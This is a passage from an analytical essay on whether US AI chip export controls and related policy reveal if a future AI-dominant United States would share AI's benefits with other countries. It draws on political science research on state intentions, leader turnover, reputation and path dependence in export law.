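The Biden administration's diffusion framework of January 2025 limited what Poland and India could buy, although neither was racing the United States to AGI. These limits seem to be better evidence that the United States is an excluding state than its controls on China are. The limits on India are also hard to reconcile with remarks in September 2022 by the administration's national security adviser, who listed India among the countries with which the United States was starting new technology partnerships (Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

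Yet a state that intended to share AI could also have had reasons to adopt the framework. Winter-Levy, who interviewed dozens of officials, companies and analysts, describes a camp that wants to keep advanced AI within a small group of close allies. Its members worry that a host government could steal a model's weights or seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, and that Chinese spies would find it easier to operate in the Gulf than in the United States. They also argue that a race among four or five countries would leave less time for safety testing than a race between two. A government that planned to share AI once the danger had passed might accept all of these arguments. The framework is therefore at best moderate evidence of an intent to exclude. The next administration also withdrew it.

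The November 2026 rule covers five countries that are not rivals. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the government wants to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. Both a sharing state and an excluding state would want to stop a rival from doing this.

Export controls affected allies more directly in June 2026. The Trump administration imposed them on Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, after disagreeing with the company about whether it was safe to deploy, and Anthropic withdrew access to the model completely. *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网科技 on coverage by the American outlet Axios, gives this account and adds that the dispute was still unsettled on 17 June. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained to Axios that the government had been willing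 to bar foreigners from America's best models suddenly and arbitrarily. A sharing state that feared a model was unsafe could impose such controls as easily as an excluding one. But the episode showed that the government would use export law against foreign users everywhere, not only those in China.

### Benefits as well as capability

The realist argument can explain why a state would withhold what a rival needs to build advanced AI, but not why it would also withhold ordinary services, medicines or income. American policy is mostly consistent with this argument. The November rule lets Chinese companies rent chips for shopping recommendations, and the government promotes AI sales to friendly countries.

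Those sales are made mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. It packages infrastructure, tools and models into complete systems that allies and partners can install. Companies in the programme get faster decisions on export licences, priority for federal credit, and diplomatic help abroad. By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). In November, the same week the remote-access rule took effect, the Commerce Department selected 33 groups of companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The department was thus restricting chips for some foreign data centres while helping American companies supply others.

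A programme like this makes it less likely that the United States would cut everyone else off from AI. It is weaker evidence of generosity, because the buyers pay and the seller keeps control of the technology. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* recommends such promotion to make American AI the default in important markets, encourage reliance on it, and limit China's ability to win new customers. A hegemon that wanted dependent customers would share these aims.

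It is also unclear how much the programme adds. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the 33 groups would have sold the same systems without its help, the programme is better evidence that American companies want customers than that their government wants to share.

### What the United States asks for in return

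Amodei's coalition would attach conditions to its offer, so conditions alone do not show that a state is excluding others. Their purpose matters more. Winter-Levy describes a strategy of "leverage", in which Washington trades access to chips for something else. Some of its supporters want buyers to report AI accidents, protect model weights from theft and check who is renting their computers. A state that wanted to share AI safely would ask for these things. Other possible demands include votes at the United Nations, military bases, better trade terms, or an end to joint exercises with China. A state that made those demands would be using access to AI to control its partners, and it might well do the same after becoming dominant.

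Actual deals mix sharing and exclusion. G42, the leading technology company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment as it sought a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft still complained about how long it took to get licences for the components. Removing Huawei equipment might protect American technology from theft, but it also takes a customer away from China. Help under the exports programme is also conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

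These conditions are probably better evidence about whether a dominant power would coerce other states than about whether it would share with them. A government that already trades chips for concessions has shown it will bargain with access, and a dominant power would have much more access to bargain with. Such a government has also shown it will let others have the technology in exchange for concessions, which a strictly excluding state would not do.

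### End conditions and stated aims

A state that meant to exclude its rival only temporarily could announce when the exclusion would end. This would give the rival a reason to settle and its partners a reason to be patient. Amodei's strategy includes a condition for ending the exclusion, since adversaries receive the benefits once they stop competing. His later essay also ties the chip ban to a "critical period" of the next several years, in which China remains well behind in making advanced chips.

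American policy has no equivalent, since the chip rules include no steps that China could take to regain free access. In his 2022 speech, three weeks before the first major controls, Sullivan said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in an interview for ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Under the older goal, the government could allow more exports once the lead was wide enough, but the goal of the largest possible lead sets no point at which it could do so.

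This is only slight evidence of an excluding state. A sharing state might also keep its terms private, for fear that the rival would pretend to meet them, and an excluding state could announce terms that it knew the rival would never accept. Sullivan was also talking about competitors, and he did not say what the United States would do with its lead if it had no competitors left.

Other official statements are hard to use as evidence for a similar reason. President Trump's order of January 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". David Fogel, a Commerce official who was promoting the exports programme, described AI in July 2026 as "a race America has to win". Such language would probably be popular at home for the president of either a sharing or an excluding state. A promise to share the gains from dominance would be more informative, though easy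 to make. Sullivan came closest. He predicted great advances in medicine, food security and clean energy and stressed cooperation with allies, but he did not say that the United States would distribute the gains.

### The same tests for China

China's conduct in AI looks more generous, but a sharing state and an excluding state would both want to act this way in China's position. Its companies release strong models with open weights, and in July 2025 its premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China has been behind in AI, and a state that is behind has less to lose by sharing. Open models win users for Chinese companies, and an international organisation might limit what the leading state can do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also predicts that China will hide its real capabilities and mislead American observers about them while it remains the weaker power, which would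 make its public conduct a poor guide to its plans.

China's export policy on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, shows how it behaves in an industry it leads. In October 2025, it announced licensing rules that covered buyers worldwide and even some foreign-made goods containing its rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign-made chips. China used the rules to bargain and suspended them the next month as part of a truce with Washington. This is evidence against the idea that China is naturally more open than the United States. It also supports the realist claim, because two very different governments restricted exports where they were ahead.

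### Beliefs about how near AGI is

A decision to sell or withhold chips may reveal more about what officials expect from AI than about their generosity or what they would do with the technology. Winter-Levy found that supporters of tight control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs soon, which would make even a short delay for China valuable. People who favour wide exports often expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, so a brief lead in the best chips would matter little.

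Suppose that a state is equally likely to be sharing or excluding, and that officials in either kind of state are equally likely to believe that AGI is near or far. If they think it is near, both kinds of state restrict chips with a probability of 0.9. If they think it is far, an excluding state restricts chips with a probability of 0.6 and a sharing state with a probability of 0.2. An observer who sees a restriction should then raise the probability that officials think AGI is near from 50% to 69%, but the probability that the state is excluding only from 50% to 58%. These numbers are invented, but a restriction will be stronger evidence of officials' beliefs about AGI than of their aims whenever those beliefs affect export policy more than aims do.

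Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) gives reasons to think that a sharing state and an excluding state would adopt the same controls. It quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces the 2022 controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. It also cites a January 2026 article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that the right policy depends largely on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all cognitive work) or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them.

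Brookings defended the sale of H200 chips because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall. But AI continued to advance during 2026, and in June the government restricted a new model, Fable 5, in the dispute over its safety. By Brookings' reasoning, such progress strengthens the case for strict controls. A government that approved chip sales in December 2025 and closed a loophole in November 2026 might therefore have changed its mind about AI without becoming any less willing to share. The November rule may also have a more local explanation, since CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026) links it to a scandal involving Nvidia.

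Strict controls do not necessarily mean that officials expect AGI soon, either. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argued that the key question is whether China can gather enough of its chips for one leading developer. It judged that China could already match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up for a while as they grew. The controls would hurt China most around 2030, if training a single model came to require millions of chips. By this reasoning, an official who expected AGI within two years might doubt that the controls would work in time, while one who expected it later might value them highly. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks denying chips matters most in the next few years.

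Beliefs about AGI can thus explain much of the policy towards China and some of the caution about placing large data centres in neutral countries. They explain much less well a demand for unrelated concessions, or a rule that favours American owners over Malaysian ones in Malaysia. Such demands and rules are better evidence of what the government wants than the controls on China are.

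## Whether a state's aims survive a change of leaders

Even if the official in Brasília could work out exactly what the US government wants to do with AI, those would be the aims of the Trump administration, which leaves office in January 2029. If the United States became dominant after that, a new president would decide whether to share, and the forecast's accuracy would depend on how closely the new president's aims resembled the old ones.

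People who think export policy reveals little tend to assume that a state's aims once it dominates AI would barely resemble its aims today. Some theorists of international relations go further, arguing that no state can know what another will want in ten years. Studies of leadership changes suggest more continuity, at least in democracies. Recent forecasts of AI progress also raise the possibility that one state might become dominant before its president changes.

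### Rosato's case against reading intentions

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can hardly ever be confident about one another's intentions, meaning their plans to threaten or use force. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) summarises his argument. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for its main rivals, and they have good reasons to hide or misrepresent them. Other governments must rely on indirect evidence, such as the state's ideology, weapons, membership of institutions and past behaviour, all of which Rosato considers unreliable. Even with access to the documents, scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony.

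Rosato concedes that past behaviour may reveal something about a state's intentions if the state still has the same leader with the same goals, in the same domestic setting, and faces the same international environment. He thinks these conditions seldom hold, because politics keeps changing. Future intentions are even harder to know. New policymakers may bring new ideas, existing ones may change their minds, and shifts in power, new technology or new alliances give any government a reason to revise its plans.

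Export controls could not meet these conditions as evidence about a hegemon, because a state that has become dominant no longer faces the international environment in which it wrote the controls, even if nothing else about it has changed. A method that also requires the state's goals to stay the same is not much help, because observers are usually trying to find out whether they will.

Rosato first made the argument at length in the journal *International Security*, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered him there a year later in *Correspondence*. All four critics had built theories on the kinds of evidence that he dismisses. Charles Glaser had argued that a state that wants only security can show it by choosing forces suited to defence. In Andrew Kydd's models, a trustworthy state can prove itself with gestures so risky that an untrustworthy one would not make them. Mark Haas had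 emphasised ideology, since leaders tend to be less afraid of governments that share their beliefs. John Owen had argued that liberal democracies recognise one another as peaceful.

In his brief, Rosato objects to each kind of evidence. Great powers rarely disarm far enough to prove anything, because doing so would leave them vulnerable. Governments could not even agree on which weapons were defensive at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Shared ideology did not stop Germany from fighting four other liberal great powers in the First World War. He answers the optimists at greater length in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, where he rejects six of their arguments. Two of these are that several weak clues can add up to a reliable one, and that a state's present intentions are a good guide to its future ones.

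Rosato also tests the theory on five periods in which great powers seem to have trusted each other, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States around 1900 and the end of the Cold War. He finds that they remained acutely uncertain of each other's intentions throughout. In a review of *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) admires the book but asks how a state can have intentions, which exist in the minds of individuals. If a state's intentions are simply those of its top leaders, they should change when the leaders do, but if they are something more, part of them may survive elections.

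A forecaster can accept most of Rosato's argument and still learn something from policy. Rosato asks whether governments can be confident enough to trust a rival with their survival, which is a very high standard. The official in Brasília only needs evidence that makes one forecast somewhat more probable than another. And since a government could reverse a policy of exclusion as well as one of sharing, Rosato's argument weakens the claim that exclusion will continue as much as it weakens any promise of generosity.

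### Type shift

Patell and Guest make a narrower claim. They accept that a state could reveal its present aims, but worry that those aims won't last. Standard models of costly signals assume that a state's aims are fixed. The state takes an action that a state with other aims would avoid, and observers can rely on what they learn from it for the rest of the game. If aims can change between the signal and the behavior it is meant to predict, even an otherwise convincing signal may fail to convince anyone.

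A new president is the most obvious cause of such a change and the easiest to predict, but the officials who work on export rules can all be replaced while the same president is in office.

Type shift is less of a problem if aims need to last only a short time. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case it would need to believe in American restraint only until it caught up. Similarly, when judging whether the leading country would share, a country that expected to build its own advanced AI within five years of the leading country would need to consider that country's aims only over those five years. Most countries probably have no such prospect, and would have to consider the aims of every later government as well.

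It is hard to decide whose aims count, because American companies are building the AI, not the government, and their chief executives don't leave office in January 2029. Patell and Guest reply that the government may buy the most important capabilities or become more closely involved with the companies, and that foreigners may treat the companies and the government as one anyway. They cite a study of Chinese military researchers, who saw Google DeepMind's successes at Go as an extension of American state power. If a company rather than a president ended up controlling access to the strongest systems, a change of president would matter less to the forecast. Export policy would also matter less, because companies mostly obey it rather than write it.

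### What happens to foreign policy when leaders change

The best evidence on how often governments change course comes from *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022), which examines changes of leader around the world between 1918 and 2018. For each change, it records whether the new leader drew support from different groups in society than the old one had, and whether the country's foreign policy changed. It does this separately for military alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade.

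One theory is that a leader with new supporters has a reason to adopt new policies, but that democratic institutions weaken the incentive and the opportunity. The results for alliances, UN votes and sanctions fit this theory, as democracies kept to their existing policies more than other countries did, even when a leader with different supporters took over. On trade, however, such a leader made a change of policy more likely in democracies and nondemocracies alike.

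Over the century as a whole, frequent elections did not make democracies less steady than their rivals. This goes against Alexis de Tocqueville's view, recounted in Rice University's *New Rice book*, that democracies were badly suited to foreign policy because their leaders and public opinion changed so often.

However, democracies could be steadier than dictatorships and still change course often enough to make a forecast unreliable, so the study does not provide a value for p, the probability in the earlier worked example that a change of leadership flips a state's aims. It does suggest that p should differ between successions. When one Republican follows another, the groups that support the president stay much the same, so Leeds and Mattes would expect less change than when a Democrat succeeds a Republican.

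They also measured governments' actions rather than their aims. A new president who disliked an alliance might keep it because the Senate or the voters insisted. The policy would then stay the same even though the president's aims differed from the predecessor's. This difference may not matter to someone forecasting conduct, as long as the same constraints still hold after the country becomes dominant.

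### Sanctions or trade?

If export controls behave like sanctions, the next president will probably keep them, but if they behave like trade policy, a president with different supporters may well change them.

Controls on China look more like sanctions in most respects. The government restricts commerce for security reasons, names the countries and companies it targets, and accepts that its own firms will lose sales. But chips are also a large industry. Nvidia wants to sell to China, American cloud companies want access to foreign markets, and since 2025 the Treasury has had a stake in the revenue. When a policy makes some groups at home richer and others poorer, new governments tend to rewrite it to favor their supporters.

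The change of administration in January 2025 is one test, because the new president had a different coalition of supporters. The Trump administration kept the licence requirements for China that it inherited. It abandoned the diffusion framework, which had rationed chips for most of the world, and approved some sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds. The basic restriction on China therefore lasted, as a sanction would, while the rules for other countries and the terms for exceptions changed with the government, as trade policy would. This is roughly what Leeds and Mattes would have predicted if they had treated the controls as a mixture of the two. But one transition can't establish a pattern, and the administration later imposed its own licence requirement on five countries outside the embargo list.

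The controls on China are the part of American policy most likely to outlast a president. They are also the part that a state planning to share AI would be most likely to have in common with a state planning to exclude others. The official in Brasília can learn more about a government's aims from how it treats countries like Brazil, but the next government can change that treatment more easily.

A decision to share AI after becoming dominant fits neither category. Giving other countries income or medicines would be more like foreign aid, which was not among the four policies in the study. Letting them have the capability itself partly resembles both joining an alliance and opening a market, and democracies are steady only on alliances when leaders change.

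### Polarization in the United States

The century that Leeds and Mattes studied may be a poor guide to American politics now. Leeds told Rice University that Brexit and Trump's changes to foreign policy might be exceptions, though she and Mattes also discuss whether polarization could alter the pattern.

The political scientist Rachel Myrick thinks partisan polarization is already making democracies' foreign policy less stable. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book, Myrick (2026) lists three advantages that scholars have traditionally seen in democracies: stable policy, credible signals to adversaries, and reliability towards allies. All three depend on voters, legislators and courts holding leaders to account, which strong partisans do badly. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with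 a foreign adversary. Half read that Kamala Harris was president and half that Donald Trump was. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. A president who expects this has little to fear from supporters when breaking with a predecessor's policy.

Myrick's main case is the nuclear deal that the Obama administration reached with Iran in 2015. During the talks, the Republican senator Tom Cotton told Iran's leaders in a letter that a later president could easily reverse any agreement. The White House had hoped for some moderate Republican support but got none that lasted, and Trump later withdrew from the deal. Myrick adds that presidents now often avoid treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and rely instead on executive agreements and non-binding commitments that their successors can drop.

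Despite polarization, sanctions on hostile governments, investment in technological competitiveness and the annual defence bill still win support from both parties in Congress, while tariffs and climate security have become more partisan. Myrick also notes that Americans are less divided over foreign policy than people in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. Controls on China seem to be bipartisan too, since the 2026 chip bills had support from both parties.

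This evidence suggests that American restrictions on a rival are more durable than American promises to anyone. A president could announce in 2030 that the United States would share the benefits of AGI with every country, but the announcement might have no more legal standing than the Iran deal. The next president could cancel it with little political damage. In the worked example, p would be larger for a sharing state than for an excluding one, and each change of leader would make exclusion somewhat more likely, whatever today's export policy is.

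That conclusion needs some caution because the bipartisan agreement Myrick describes is about competing with adversaries. It does not imply that both parties want to keep AI from Brazil. Members of Congress who agree on restricting chips may also disagree on why. Some may want to weaken China permanently, while others may want to hold it back only until the danger has passed.

### Do reputations belong to leaders or to countries?

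Foreign governments have to judge whether American aims will survive a change of leaders, and their judgment affects whether they rely on the United States or build their own AI. Renshon and colleagues ran two survey experiments on how people make such judgments.

The first experiment, in August 2014, had 1,804 participants, all Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimated how likely A was to back down. Several details varied at random: whether A had stood firm or given in during both of its last two crises, whether its current leader or the previous one had been in charge then, whether A's leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little, and the balance of military and economic power.

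A record of standing firm raised the average estimate of the chance that country A would stand firm from 35% to 80%. A record set under a previous leader still raised the estimate by about 35 percentage points, an effect the researchers call a country-specific reputation. If the same leader was still in office, the estimate rose by about 18 points more.

In February 2015 a further 3,177 Americans read a longer and more realistic account of a crisis between the United States and Iran. Iran's record of standing firm raised the estimate from 32% to 66%. The regression results imply an effect of about 30 points when the record belonged to Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, the previous president, and about 7 points more when it belonged to Hassan Rouhani, who was then in office. The leader's part was therefore nearer a quarter of the country's part than a half. (The paper's text gives the country effect as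 38 points, but this looks like the figure for an unchanged leader.)

| | Country A and Country B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,804 | 3,177 |
| Average effect of a record of standing firm | 45 points | 34 points |
| Effect if a previous leader made the record | about 35 points | about 30 points |
| Extra effect if the current leader made it | about 18 points | about 7 points |

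Participants paid more attention to the leader when the leader had more influence. In the first experiment, the extra effect rose from 16 points for a leader with very little control to 24 for one with complete control. In the second, it rose from 5 to 11. The experiments were designed to test this theory.

The size of the country effect is a little surprising. In the researchers' mathematical model, a new leader with full control is an independent draw, so the predecessor's record should not affect a rational observer's estimates. Yet in the first experiment, participants who read that the leader had complete control still shifted their estimates by 28 points based on a previous leader's record. They may have assumed too much continuity, or they may have reasonably thought that a country tends to choose similar leaders because the same schools, parties or voters produce them.

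The experiments measure what observers infer, not whether those inferences are correct. They also concern firmness in a crisis, and every participant was American, whereas the people interpreting American export policy will be foreign. Still, the experiments suggest that foreigners will hold a president's chip controls against the next president, perhaps more than they should.

To apply the theory, an official would ask who decides each part of export policy. President Trump announced the sale of H200 chips himself while much of Congress wanted stricter rules, so that decision is evidence mainly about him. Presidents of both parties have kept the basic licence requirement for China, and Congress supports it, so it is better evidence about the United States.

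### The dispute over past actions

Political scientists disagree about whether a state's past actions affect how other governments judge it at all. In their review of the debate, Renshon and colleagues cite Jonathan Mercer, who argued in 1996 that a state acquires a reputation only if observers explain its behaviour by its character. If they attribute the behaviour to circumstances, they expect it to change when the circumstances do. Daryl Press found in 2005 that leaders judged an opponent's resolve by its power and interests, not by its past actions. By Mercer's argument, a foreign ministry that thinks any country with a close rival would restrict chip exports is attributing the controls to circumstances, so it should not expect them to continue once the rival has gone.

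On the other side, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in a 2015 statistical study that states' records in earlier disputes helped predict whether they would get into later ones. Renshon and colleagues agree with them, and give two reasons why historians might miss the effect of reputation in the archives. Officials rarely write down what everyone in the room already believes. Past behaviour may also influence officials' beliefs about a state's interests, in which case a historian who reads about those interests is seeing an effect of reputation without recognising it.

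In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain disputes the statistical finding because the study counts whether a state won or lost its last dispute, without measuring what other governments thought of its resolve. In her view, it shows only that states that are good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. Her own research on American threats between 1945 and 2007 found that the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to force another state to act, yet most of those it made after the Cold War failed. In 2003, Saddam Hussein believed that the Americans would attack, but he resisted anyway because he doubted that they would accept the losses needed to overthrow him.

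Her explanation is that a state can be firm in one way and not in another. It may be ready to start a war but unwilling to bear the losses of a long one, so its record of starting wars is little guide to how they will end. The same could be true of AI. A state's long record of denying chips to a military rival may be a good guide to whether it will keep denying them, but a poor guide to whether it will sell cheap medicines to a country it has never quarrelled with.

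Observers may learn different things from the same government action, even an informative one. *Price of Peace* describes two survey experiments with members of the American public about the Iran nuclear deal. People who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs after a costly, reassuring signal, so the signal pushed opinions further apart. If foreign officials respond similarly, evidence of American openness would mostly persuade governments that already trusted the United States. Most of these studies are about war, and nobody has run an equivalent test on export controls.

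### How many presidents before AGI?

This matters only if leaders change before a dominant state decides what to share. People arguing about AI policy used to assume they would. If AGI was twenty years away, several presidents would serve before it arrived, and the persistence factor from the worked example would shrink to very little.

Forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so on this forecast Donald Trump will probably be president when AGI arrives,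 and the people who wrote the November rule may still be in their jobs.

In that case, the objection that different people will decide would not apply to the first decisions, because the same leader would make them. This would meet Rosato's first condition for learning from past behaviour, that the leader is the same, but not his condition about the international environment.

But dominance could come some years after AGI. An American company might build AGI in 2027 with a Chinese competitor less than a year behind, and the United States might need several more years to turn the lead into military or economic superiority, if it could do so at all. Dominance in 2031 would come under Trump's successor even if the AI Futures Project were exactly right about the technology. Suppose there is an even chance of dominance before January 2029, and otherwise one change of leader with the invented flip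 probability of 0.2. The persistence factor is then 0.8.

A hegemon that lasted fifty years would also have to decide again and again whether to share, by licensing its models, lowering its prices or paying other countries a dividend. If it remained a democracy, voters could replace its leaders a dozen times, and the official in Brasília could learn little about the later leaders from 2026 export policy. The first leaders' aims would matter much more if their decisions were hard to reverse, such as giving away model weights or using the country's advantage to disarm its rivals.

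Policy can also change under the same president. The Trump administration changed direction on chip exports to China several times between April 2025 and November 2026. An observer who inferred the president's aims from any one of these decisions would have been surprised by the next. The decisions may all have served one steady aim, such as getting the best price for American technology without letting China catch up. If so, an observer would have needed to see several of them to identify it.

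### China under Xi Jinping

In China, by contrast, Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and the country abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018. Xi is 73, but no rule prevents him from staying on when the party next chooses its leadership, at a congress due in 2027. If China became dominant in the next several years, he could easily be the person who decided what to share.

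Present Chinese policy is a better guide in one respect, because there may be no change of leader to allow for. The theory of Renshon and colleagues implies that observers should attach much of China's reputation to Xi personally, since he has so much influence over what it does. They would then learn a good deal about the next few years but have to reassess China when he leaves. Leeds and Mattes give this some support, having found that nondemocracies were less consistent than democracies in alliances, UN voting and sanctions when leaders changed. The party might limit the change by choosing a successor who resembled Xi, and a successor who relied on the same supporters would have less reason to change policy.

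A leader's conduct can also change during a long tenure. One letter to *International Security*, reproduced in ChinaMed (2026), disputes an article that found continuity in Chinese statements of intent. The letter argues that even if Beijing's goals haven't changed, it has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, and cites its clashes with its neighbours as evidence. China's worldwide licensing rules for rare earths also came and went under a single leader.

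## Laws, agencies and habits that keep export controls in place

Export policy may reveal what a government wants, and it can also shape what later governments do. A president who took office in 2029 with no wish to keep AI from Brazil would still inherit a licensing law, officials trained to apply it and companies organised around it. They might keep these in place because changing them would be too much trouble.

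### Path dependence and unchanged interests

Social scientists call this path dependence, though many use the term loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that the term, used broadly, may mean only that history matters. Pierson prefers a narrower meaning, taken from the political scientist Margaret Levi, that once a country has started on a course, it becomes very hard to reverse. Each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because the existing course becomes more attractive compared with the alternatives. Economists call this increasing returns.

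Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, adds that the path must begin with a contingent event, one that earlier conditions cannot explain, and that later events must then follow with something like inertia. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), which quotes this definition, gives the example of American interstate highways. The government favoured cars over rail in the 1950s, and it is now difficult to create a passenger rail system that pays for itself.

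If the realist argument is right, every leading state with a close rival would have restricted chips in 2022. The controls were then not contingent, and Mahoney would not call their survival path dependence, however long they lasted. A forecaster doesn't need Mahoney's condition that the starting point be contingent, because the forecast depends on whether the controls become harder to remove, which can happen whether or not they began by accident.

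Export controls are path dependent if they would continue after the original reason for them has gone. A government that restricts chips every year because it fears China every year can look path dependent, but it is responding to the same interest each time and should stop when the fear does. David (1994) gives the handshake as an example of a custom that has lost its purpose. It probably began as a way to show a stranger that one's hand held no weapon, and people kept shaking hands long after they had stopped worrying about weapons.

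Pierson illustrates increasing returns with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If red stands for a new restriction and black for a relaxation, then after five reds in a row the urn holds six red balls and one black, so the next draw has a 6/7 (about 86%) chance of being red. A government that restricts exports because its officials fear a rival could instead be like a weighted coin that comes up "restrict" 86% of the time. After five restrictions in a row, an observer would struggle to tell whether the government was behaving like the urn or the coin. If the rival then collapsed and the coin became fair, the coin's probability of another restriction would fall to 50% at once, while the urn's would still be 86%.

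A government can lift export controls once its rival has gone, but whether it does depends partly on how far ahead it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lifting the controls would then bring gains of 2 a year but cause a one-off loss equal to the number of years they had been in force, because more companies and officials come to depend on them over time. A government that looks four years ahead expects gains of 8, so it lifts the controls if the rival disappears after three years and keeps them if the rival disappears after ten. A government that looks only one year ahead expects a gain of 2 and keeps them in both cases. Pierson thinks such short horizons are common in politics, and quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, who in 1981 refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

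Mahoney also describes reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next, and the growth of the chip controls looks a lot like one. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its rules first when Nvidia designed chips to fit under the thresholds and again when Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Each step depended on the government still wanting to keep chips from China. Repeated tightening is therefore not in itself a sign that the controls would outlive their purpose.

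### A law with no end date

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has no expiry date. Its predecessor, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed for the last time in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. If the United States became the dominant AI power, its president would keep the power to license exports under the 2018 Act without having to declare or renew an emergency.

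The change may matter less than it seems, because George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump all renewed the emergency on schedule, and by the end renewal was a formality. This is good evidence of habit, and it suggests that a law with an end date can last nearly as long as a permanent one.

The Act also does not require anyone to restrict AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes it as authorising controls and a list of foreign companies and uses that threaten national security. Because the Bureau can skip public comment, it can loosen controls quickly as well as tighten them. This helped it issue the remote access rule quickly in November 2026. A year earlier, it let the Bureau suspend its extension of the company blacklist to affiliates about six weeks after publishing the extension. A future president who wanted to share chips could also use this freedom to act quickly.

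Old laws may influence new rules less visibly, through the categories that the new rules borrow. The remote access control covers companies from countries under an American arms embargo. China is one of them because the United States stopped selling it weapons after the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. Officials writing a rule about AI in 2026 would have named China anyway. They would have had less reason to name Libya and Sudan, two poor countries that Johnson also lists and that nobody expects to build AGI. These countries seem to have lost access because the existing list was convenient, although their embargoes had nothing to do with AI. The government may instead worry that Chinese developers would set up companies there, but this seems less likely.

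### Defaults and votes

A licensing presumption sets the default outcome when no senior official takes an interest in an application. A presumption of denial makes refusal more likely in these routine cases, because an official who wants to approve a sale has to argue for an exception. It does little to stop a president who wants to allow sales, as the administration showed in January 2026 when it moved some chips for China to case-by-case review.

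The Entity List, the government's blacklist of foreign companies and organisations, is more strongly biased toward keeping controls in place. A committee with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, last checked for updates in August 2026, has the same text.

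Adding a company takes at least three of the four agencies' votes, while removing one takes all four. If each agency were equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, independently of the others, an addition would pass with a probability of 5/16, or 31%, and a removal with a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. Neutral agencies would therefore be five times as likely to approve an addition as a removal. Real agencies do not vote independently, but the rules still clearly make it easier to add a company than to remove one.

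The voting rules are reversed for trusted buyers. A foreign company can become a "validated end-user", which lets it receive approved items without a separate licence each time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to grant this status but only a majority to remove it. Under both procedures, disagreement among the agencies tends to leave foreign companies with less access.

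The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) gave blacklisted companies an explicit right to request removal, and the committee must regularly review whether the reasons for each listing still apply. An agency that loses a vote can appeal to two higher bodies, neither of which has to be unanimous, and finally to the president. One department can therefore block a removal only until the others care enough to appeal, so the voting rule probably protects obscure listings much better than famous ones.

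Some legislators wanted to make the controls even harder to loosen. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have written a licensing policy for certain listed companies into statute. The committee could have departed from that policy only if a majority of the members who had voted for the listing agreed, so agencies that had opposed the listing would have had no say in softening it.

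None of these votes determines the basic licence requirement for chips going to China. The committee can only recommend changes to the wider regulations, and the Bureau makes those changes by issuing a rule.

### When Congress writes the restriction

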